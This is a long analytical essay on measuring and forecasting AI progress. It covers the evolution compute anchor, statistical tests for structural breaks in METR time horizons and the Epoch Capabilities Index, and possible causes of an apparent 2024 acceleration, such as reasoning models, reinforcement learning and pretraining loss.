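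Sempere's own objection was that rerunning evolution also means simulating the world in which the animals live. This adds little computation if a crude world is enough. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running the hardware for the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would add only $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Simulating every molecule might take $10^{60}$ FLOP, and nobody knows how detailed the world must be for intelligence to evolve.

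### What AI progress since 2020 adds

Attempts to build AI can test how hard intelligence is to produce in a way that human evolution cannot, because people would still have been here to see the attempts fail. If there were no smooth path from simple learning systems to human-level abilities, AI models should have stopped improving as developers enlarged them. Instead, the time horizon on METR's software tasks rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to as much as 27 hours in 2026. This is evidence against a great barrier between crow-level and human-level abilities, at least for engineers building AI.

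The success of language models is weaker evidence about how lucky evolution was, because the models learn from text that people wrote and so start with much of what human brains and cultures had already worked out. This hardly matters for a timeline, since a forecaster wants to know how hard the problem is for engineers who have that text.

The computation used has also stayed far below the evolution anchor. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, estimates that training GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP and reports that the computation available for training has since grown 3.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate gives about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Better algorithms have also made each operation about three times as effective each year, so the total is equivalent to roughly $10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 methods. This exceeds the anchor for a single human lifetime but is still about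 twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

In 2022 one of Erdil's commenters argued that the success of deep learning had already made the evolution anchor too improbable to consider. Erdil answered that the anchor was an upper bound, and that a decade of growth in training runs could not show that $10^{40}$ FLOP would be unnecessary. His logic was right, because success with less computation does not contradict an upper bound. But the bound becomes less useful as AI approaches the milestone with fewer FLOP.

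The anchor now has little influence on forecasts. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered all the biological anchors less informative than two years earlier, because forecasters could extrapolate measured trends instead. Alexander finds that dropping the highest and lowest anchors barely changes Cotra's forecast, which was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

The evolution anchor still matters to someone who expects current methods to stall and wants to know how long a brute-force fallback might take. If effective computation kept growing about tenfold a year, as it has recently, the selection correction would delay that fallback by about four years with five hard steps, or about twenty with only one. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for so long, so the real delays would probably be longer.

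## Test whether the pace of progress changed

AI forecasters now rely mostly on measured trends rather than comparisons with biology, so if an event changed AI timelines, the measurements should show a change. A structural break is a date at which the process behind a series of measurements changes. Several analyses of AI capability find a structural break in 2024, after which progress was roughly twice as fast. The reliability of these analyses depends on which models the researchers plotted, what scale they used and how they looked for the break.

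### Which models and which dates

Most charts of AI progress include only models that set a record when they came out. That is reasonable for tracking the best AI, but a model can set a record through lucky measurement as well as ability. If two equally capable models each have a random measurement error with standard deviation $s$, the higher result is too high by $0.56s$ on average. With ten such models, the average excess is $1.54s$. If $s$ is half a doubling of the time horizon, going from two such models to ten raises the record by about half a doubling without any progress. Only error that differs between models has this effect. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in their time horizon estimates were highly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result together, so the real bias is probably smaller.

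The alternative is to plot every major release from the leading companies. That depends less on luck, but nobody measures every model. METR warns that its list of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that inform judgments about risk. Its time horizons page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

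Each model also needs a date, and Kwa and colleagues used the day its developer first announced it. That date is right for measuring what the public could use, but a laboratory's own pace depends on when it finished the model. METR (2026) made its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that gap equals about 0.4 doublings.

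If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes over time, release dates give a distorted measure of the pace of progress, whereas a constant delay only moves every point on the chart by the same amount. Suppose the delay shrinks from six months to two over two years of releases. The models released in those 24 months then represent 28 months of work, so progress looks 17% faster than it was. If the delay grows from two months to six, progress looks 17% slower.

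Companies don't release every model they develop. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A withheld model leaves a gap in the chart that looks like a slowdown, even if research has not slowed, and the company's next release then looks like a jump. If companies hold back models because they are unusually capable, public charts will understate progress, and the error will grow as more companies do this.

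How often a company releases models can change the apparent pace of progress even when it withholds nothing. Suppose AI improves steadily but a company releases a model once a year. Its best public model is six months out of date on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average falls to half a month, so the public gains an extra 5.5 months of progress during the switch even though research has not sped up. Counting how often the record changes is even more misleading. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines that Anthropic is the only company still improving and has one very strong model in reserve. Releasing only that model in January 2027 would add one step to the ranking, but releasing a hundred small upgrades leading up to it would look like an unprecedented burst of progress.

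### Whether the scale has equal units

Lewis's main objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. Lewis argues that without equal units, nobody can say whether AI is accelerating.

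If scores rise over time along any curve $y = f(t)$, replacing each score $y$ with $f^{-1}(y)$ turns the chart into a straight line, because $f^{-1}(f(t)) = t$, and keeps the models in the same order. A bend in a single chart is therefore evidence that the pace of progress changed only if there is a reason to prefer the original scale.

Although an hour is a fixed unit of time, equal increases in a model's time horizon don't represent equal gains in capability. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, has one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, this step would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Researchers avoid this problem by plotting the logarithm of the horizon, which counts each doubling as an equal step. Lewis found that the logarithm rises almost in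 proportion to the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with one doubling for each additional 6% of tasks. He suspects that the exponential growth reflects how steeply human working time rises as tasks get harder, more than anything about AI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale, gets its units from an assumption. Epoch AI models the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

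$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ has the same form for every benchmark. This assumption determines how much capability a rise from 27% to 50% represents, and other curves fit the data about equally well.

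Lewis offers an explanation for the apparent break in 2024. METR's original tasks were either very short (1 to 30 seconds) or longer (mostly a minute or more). The longer tasks require many steps in a row, which magnifies small differences between models. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. A steady improvement in the success rate per step would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. The ECI could have a similar problem where older and newer benchmarks meet, because many new benchmarks for maths, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and Lewis calculates that their discrimination is about 1.5 times that of earlier ones. In that case both measures would be distorted in the same way, and their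 agreement would not confirm the break.

He calls his own evidence far from conclusive, and part of it doesn't fit the dates well. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four or five minutes, much longer than the longest of the short tasks, a year before the supposed break. Kwa and colleagues did find that horizons grew faster from 2023 to 2025, measured without the short tasks, than over the whole period from 2019. The difference was about 20%, much less than a doubling of the pace.

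Data from developers who lag behind the leaders could help show whether a bend in the trend comes from a fault in the capability scale or a general speed-up. If the scale is at fault, the trend for a developer a year behind should bend about a year later, when its models reach the same level of capability. If the whole field sped up in 2024, that developer's trend should also bend in 2024, at a lower level. Only a bend in 2024 would be decisive, because a later bend could also occur if the developer took a year to copy new methods.

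Money has equal units, and Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad option. But they can also mislead, because the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when each company's growth rate is constant. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 1 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

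A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by predicting when models will pass a fixed level, because the scale then only has to rank models correctly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses her predictions from 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks. This is only weak evidence that progress was faster than the long-run trend, because METR had changed its tasks since she made her predictions.

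### Why a break found by searching needs stronger evidence

Suppose a researcher has a long series of monthly growth rates and suspects that the average changed at a date $t^*$. She can compare the average growth $\bar g$ before and after:

$$W(t^*) = \left(\frac{\bar g_{\text{after}} - \bar g_{\text{before}}}{\text{SE}}\right)^2$$

SE is the standard error of the difference. If the pace never changed, $W$ exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, provided the analyst chose the date in advance, perhaps because a law took effect that day. People who look for a break in AI progress have usually seen the chart first. In effect, they calculate $W$ for every possible date and report the largest value. In a long series with no break, that maximum exceeds 3.84 roughly 40% of the time, even if they leave out the first and last 15% of the series. This is the same mistake as noticing a bad year for AI and then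 calculating the odds as if one had picked the year beforehand.

The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the proper thresholds in 1993 and corrected his table in 2003. For a search of this kind with one parameter, the 5% threshold is 8.68, so the change has to be at least 2.9 times its standard error, compared with 2.0 for a date chosen in advance. Andrews's table does not cover sloping trend lines, but a researcher can find their thresholds by simulation. She generates thousands of straight trends with the same release dates and scatter as the real data, searches each for its best break, and counts how many of these false breaks look as convincing as the one she found in the real data.

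A similar correction applies to single models. Kwa and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend, and that chance alone would put it so far above with a probability of only 0.6%. But they had measured 12 record-level models. If a result that far above the trend would have attracted attention for any of them, the chance of at least one such result was about 7%. Since o3 was among the newest models, it was a natural one to check, so the appropriate probability lies between 0.6% and 7%.

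Measurements close in time also tend to err in the same direction, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Companies often build several releases on the same underlying model, and one period's releases may happen to suit the tests. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5 and halves with each further release, the variance of an average over a long series is three times what the standard formula gives. An apparent $W$ of 9 is then really 3, which would not be significant even for a date chosen in advance. Replacing 20 releases with a daily series of the best available model makes the problem much worse, because its hundreds of points contain no more information than the original 20.

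The opposite error is to conclude too quickly that nothing changed. For a bend at a known date, with $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years on each side, the standard error of the change in slope is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{6.9\,s}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the typical scatter of a model around the trend. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, which adds 1.3 doublings a year, and models scatter around the trend by 0.7 doublings. With one year of data on each side and 12 models in all, the standard error is 1.4 doublings a year, and the usual 5% test detects the change only about 15% of the time. With two years on each side and 24 models, it succeeds about 74% of the time. Searching for the date and allowing for autocorrelation lower both figures. A researcher who finds no break in the first year after an event has learned very little about whether there was one.

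### Epoch AI's test

The most thorough public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares how well different curves predict held-out data. It covers four measures, mostly from 2023 onwards: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

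Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, which address several of the problems with choosing models. One version keeps only models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two are daily series. One carries the current record forward until a new model beats it, and the other draws a straight line between successive records so that frequent releases do not by themselves look like faster progress.

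The researchers then fitted eight curves to each dataset. In the formulas, $t$ is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
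| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | At most one change, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

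A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for success), to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This study uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so even the straight line means exponential growth in hours.

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, even if it is the wrong curve, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest part of the data, measured its errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML. They measured errors at the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the six-month figure. To see whether the ranking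 of the curves changed, they also removed one observation at a time, or one 10% block from the daily series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, they found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The pair of separate lines was the best curve across these three. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

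Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of extending the trend. The choice of curve affects timelines because progress settles at a new steady pace after a single break but keeps getting faster under smooth acceleration.

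The agreement of the three measures is also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the maths index shares benchmarks with the ECI. The winning curve benefited from hindsight too. Few people in January 2024 would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, since no company had yet released one. Holding back later data keeps the curve from being fitted to them, but the researchers still knew which curves were worth trying.

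WeirdML might be an exception because recent training has not focused on working with five attempts and no tools. Progress on WeirdML might also have sped up without Epoch AI detecting it, since Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated all mostly concern maths or programming. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

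### When the break came

A contributor to LessWrong examined METR's record-setting models separately, comparing a straight line with two lines joined at a break. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the data, $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower value is better, so an additional parameter helps only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding it. The broken line had the lower value. With 20 observations, the penalty for its two extra parameters, a new slope and a break date, is $2\ln 20$, or about 6. That is less demanding than Andrews's threshold of 8.68, although his was designed for a simpler problem.

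One reader with years of experience using such regressions predicted that the break would move by several months if some of the data were missing. The contributor had already been running thousands of trials, each with a random 20% of the models removed, and now recorded the break date in each one. The median was 2024.31, or late April 2024, and half of the estimates fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35, a span of less than three months. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was much wider, from 2023.00 to 2024.36, and extended mostly toward earlier dates.

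The break was more stable than the reader expected, but these percentiles are not a confidence interval, because any two trials share most of their models. For a well-behaved statistic, the spread across samples that each leave out a fifth of the data is only about half the true standard error, and the date of a break is not especially well behaved. The sharp upper limit is probably an artifact of release dates. With so few models, the fitted break tends to fall near particular releases, and OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, or 2024.36.

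The range still matters for explaining the break, since the median is about five months earlier than the first public reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview.

### How the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen by about half since March 2025. During that time the models, the tasks and the starting date of the trend have all changed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raised the possibility that the doubling time had already shortened to four months in 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* split the data by year and found a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

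METR then revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, for a total of 228. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov recorded METR's estimate from 20 February 2026, which included two more models. In November, METR moved to another set with much longer tasks.

| Source | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
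| Kwa and colleagues | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 (166–240) |
| Kwa and colleagues | Original | 2024 | 143 |
| METR, January 2026 | Original | Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) |
| METR, January 2026 | Original | Since 2024 | 109 |
| METR, January 2026 | Revised | Since 2023 | 131 (107–161) |
| METR, January 2026 | Revised | Since 2024 | 89 |
| akimakimov, February 2026 | Revised | Since 2023 | 123 (100–149) |
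| Kinniment and colleagues | New and harder | Public models | About 110 |

The pace appears to have nearly doubled between the first row (March 2025) and the last (November 2026), mostly because the later estimate measures recent models separately. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks, almost the same as the November figure. If the break is real, the faster pace began in 2024 but was not visible in the long-run average.

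The choice of tasks accounts for some of the rest. When METR revised them, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 21 months between the two releases, the horizon doubled four times on the original tasks, or once every 5.2 months, and 5.9 times on the revised tasks, or once every 3.6 months. These two estimates moved more than most, but the models had not changed. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

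For the same reason, a trend should not combine figures from different task sets. Within the new set alone, the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. But Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and comparing that with the November figure of 27 hours for the best public models gives only 1.2 doublings in about nine months, as if AI had returned to its old pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate does not yet show one.

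Very short periods can give extreme estimates. For example, akimakimov calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the six months before February 2026. By then, the newest models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress even at the faster pace. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 31 revised tasks that take eight hours or longer had measured human times, and researchers had estimated the others.

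The human times could also bias the estimated pace of progress. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, though nobody outside METR can check this with the published data. If it did, they would have finished those tasks faster than typical professionals, so METR would have underestimated the best models' horizons and overestimated the doubling time.

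Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, but by early 2026 the two trends seemed to diverge. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at 50%, and on trend or slightly below it at 80%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had improved quickly until o3 and then returned to its earlier slope. Others in that discussion suspected that the newest 50% estimates were noisy. A speed-up that appears at only one success rate is weak evidence that AI progress in general has sped up.

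All these figures concern tasks with clear success criteria. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tests of judgment that METR added in November. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-implied horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months is too short to establish a separate trend,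 for the same reasons that it is too short to establish a speed-up.

### Whether there was a second break

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress, which would imply a second break after the one in 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the baseline is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the estimate's interval is roughly 1.3 to 3 times that pace. The baseline period begins around the time of the 2024 break, so the estimated doubling is from an already faster pace.

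A few months earlier the evidence was thin. In the spring of 2026, Todd considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it on trend, but a commenter pointed out that these were converted from the same Anthropic data. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But the tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR could hardly have distinguished an on-trend model from one well above the trend.

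Todd also specified in advance what would count as confirmation, including whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. Choosing a test before the results arrive avoids searching for a break afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, which supports a real change. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case. It also discloses that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

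## Find out what caused a speed-up

AI progress probably sped up in 2024, and people have proposed at least five causes. Developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did more reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks that a computer can check. They let models use more computation per answer. They may also have found better training data, and investors were giving them more money for chips. Each cause would have changed the pace at a different time and left different trends unchanged.

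| Possible cause | When the pace should change | What should not speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | With the first reasoning models, in September 2024 | Models that answer immediately |
| Reinforcement learning | When companies scaled it up, possibly months before releasing a reasoning model | Tasks that computers cannot easily check |
| More computation per answer | When models began to write much more before answering | Tests that limit attempts or length |
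| Better training data | When a company changed its data | Companies without the new data |
| More investment | After spending began to grow faster | Companies without the extra money |

### What the timing rules out

The LessWrong contributor who dated the break in METR's series to late April 2024 noticed that several models without built-in written reasoning were already on the faster trend. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. If the April date is right, written reasoning can't have started the acceleration, though it may have sustained it.

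But METR's series could put the break too early. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons in that range can lengthen quickly without much improvement in the models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) places the break on the ECI in mid-to-late 2024, close enough to o1's release that written reasoning could still be the cause.

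Reinforcement learning fits either date, because a company can use it for months before releasing a model that reasons at length. Some LessWrong readers suspected that it explained why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering even though it wasn't a reasoning model. Companies rarely disclose how they train their models, so outsiders can't date this cause with confidence.

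Timing counts against investment. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at a constant rate can sustain steady progress, but it doesn't explain a change of pace in 2024. (An average over six years could hide a change, and it doesn't show how companies divided the computation between kinds of training.)

Timing also rules out a sixth explanation, which became popular later, that AI was speeding up its own development by writing code. On the Alignment Forum, popst pointed out that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding tools were good enough to help researchers much.

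### Models with the same pretraining

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning and other adjustments come afterwards. Researchers measure the first stage by the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, on text that the model has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

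Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. Developers can measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it possible to compare models with equally good pretraining but later training of different quality.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. The record ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the 22-point gap is about 19 months of progress, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years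 later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

Better pretraining data and bigger pretraining runs are therefore poor explanations of the acceleration at OpenAI, since either should have lowered the loss. Better data for the later stages of training could still have mattered, and other developers may have relied more on pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the record for such models, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. That leaves about half of the progress to be explained by improvements in pretraining.

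Comparing GPT-4o with o3 cannot separate the other three causes, because o3 had more reinforcement learning, wrote out its reasoning and used more computation per answer. Epoch AI's test has the same problem. Its best-fitting curve had separate trends for reasoning models and the rest, but Epoch AI acknowledges that all three changes happened within the same few months. Almost all the reasoning models are also newer than the others, so their trend includes the effects of anything else that changed in late 2024.

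WeirdML is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, but its early record is so short that a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Models can reason before each of their five attempts, so if written reasoning were the whole cause of the speed-up on other measures, WeirdML should have sped up too. A steady trend would fit reinforcement learning aimed at other kinds of task, or computation that helps mainly when a model can keep trying.

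*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with costlier models, which is some evidence about the role of computation per answer. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. If both double at the same rate, AI does an hour's worth of human work for the same price as before, and companies can afford to continue. However, this check measures affordability rather than the cause of the progress, because a model's longer horizon could come entirely from extra computation even if the model is still cheap to run.

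It may be impossible, even in principle, to say how much each cause contributed to a speed-up. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems. Longer answers alone raise this to 25%, reinforcement learning alone raises it to 30%, and both together raise it to 60%, because the training teaches the model to use the extra length. Longer answers then add 5 percentage points if they are introduced first and 30 if they are introduced second. Even if experiments established all four percentages, there would be no single correct way to divide the gain between the two causes.

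### OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in late 2025

Comparing companies can also help identify the cause. According to nostalgebraist, the ECI record began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, and OpenAI then held the record for a while. Anthropic's pace didn't change this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The data are sparse, but the difference in dates is evidence against causes that should have affected both companies at once, such as a general rise in investment. It is also some evidence against a fault in the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 130 in mid-2024, slightly above GPT-4o, so a fault around that level should have changed both companies' trends at about the same time.

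The comparison also bears on METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Many people credited coding agents, which write and test software on their own, but nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI also had coding agents by late 2025, but its ECI trend did not steepen a second time. That favours nostalgebraist's explanation, unless coding agents were offsetting a slowdown in some other source of progress at OpenAI.

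### A boost that should have run out

A method can speed up progress only temporarily. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter argued that this was happening with reinforcement learning. Companies had started with very little of it, so they could increase it much faster than their total computation. Suppose reinforcement learning begins at 1% of the computation used for pretraining, while total budgets grow fivefold a year. Until it matches pretraining, it can grow by a factor of 100 on top of the growth in budgets. After that, it can grow only as fast as budgets do. The commenter expected this to move the time-horizon trend forward once, by less than a year. popst likewise suspected that expensive methods were speeding up progress temporarily because they had started at a very low level.

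If progress runs at a faster pace $g'$ for a time $T$, it ends up ahead of the old trend by

$$T\left(\frac{g'}{g} - 1\right)$$

If the doubling time is 3.6 months instead of 7 for $T$ months, the lead is about $0.94\,T$ months, so it stays under a year only if the faster pace lasts less than 13 months.

In August 2025 the argument looked right. Between a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon on METR's original tasks had doubled only once more than the old trend predicted, which put it seven months ahead. But in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace held from August 2025, it added another 14 months, for a total lead of 21 months.

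The ECI has not returned to its old pace either. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of 13 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September, so the rise continued at about 14 points a year. The pace before reasoning models was roughly half that, and growth at that pace after March would have put the September record near 162. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the last six months are weak evidence on their own, but the ECI has stayed on the faster trend since April 2025.

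The forecast of a return to the old trend has therefore been wrong so far, though its premise about reinforcement learning could still be correct. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's pretraining improved starting with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026. If gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking just as gains from pretraining picked up again, overall progress could have continued at the same rate.

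### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The evidence for that revival comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that AI developers use such figures to set shared safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

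Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models by release date and fits two lines that meet at a break. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

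The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope is so small. At 0.022 a year, the fitted line falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, which is less than the drop of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The slow average combines that early drop with a long stall, and almost any renewed progress would look fast by comparison.

In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, was catching up. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then the company also had far more computing power than its stalled pretraining had been using. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and followed with a few larger training runs, some of which may have overlapped.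 Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat".

Catching up could explain much of the speed-up. The loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, a rate of 0.156 a year. If that fall includes two earlier years of research, it represents 33 months of work, and the rate drops to 0.043 a year. That is about twice the earlier average instead of seven times, and the earlier average is low because it includes the stall.

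The measurement could also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer, each would be harder to predict, and the loss per token would rise by about 0.045 with no change in the model's ability. Uncorrected figures would then understate progress before 2026 by that amount, and correcting them would reduce the ratio from seven to a little over four. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its test data are limited, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

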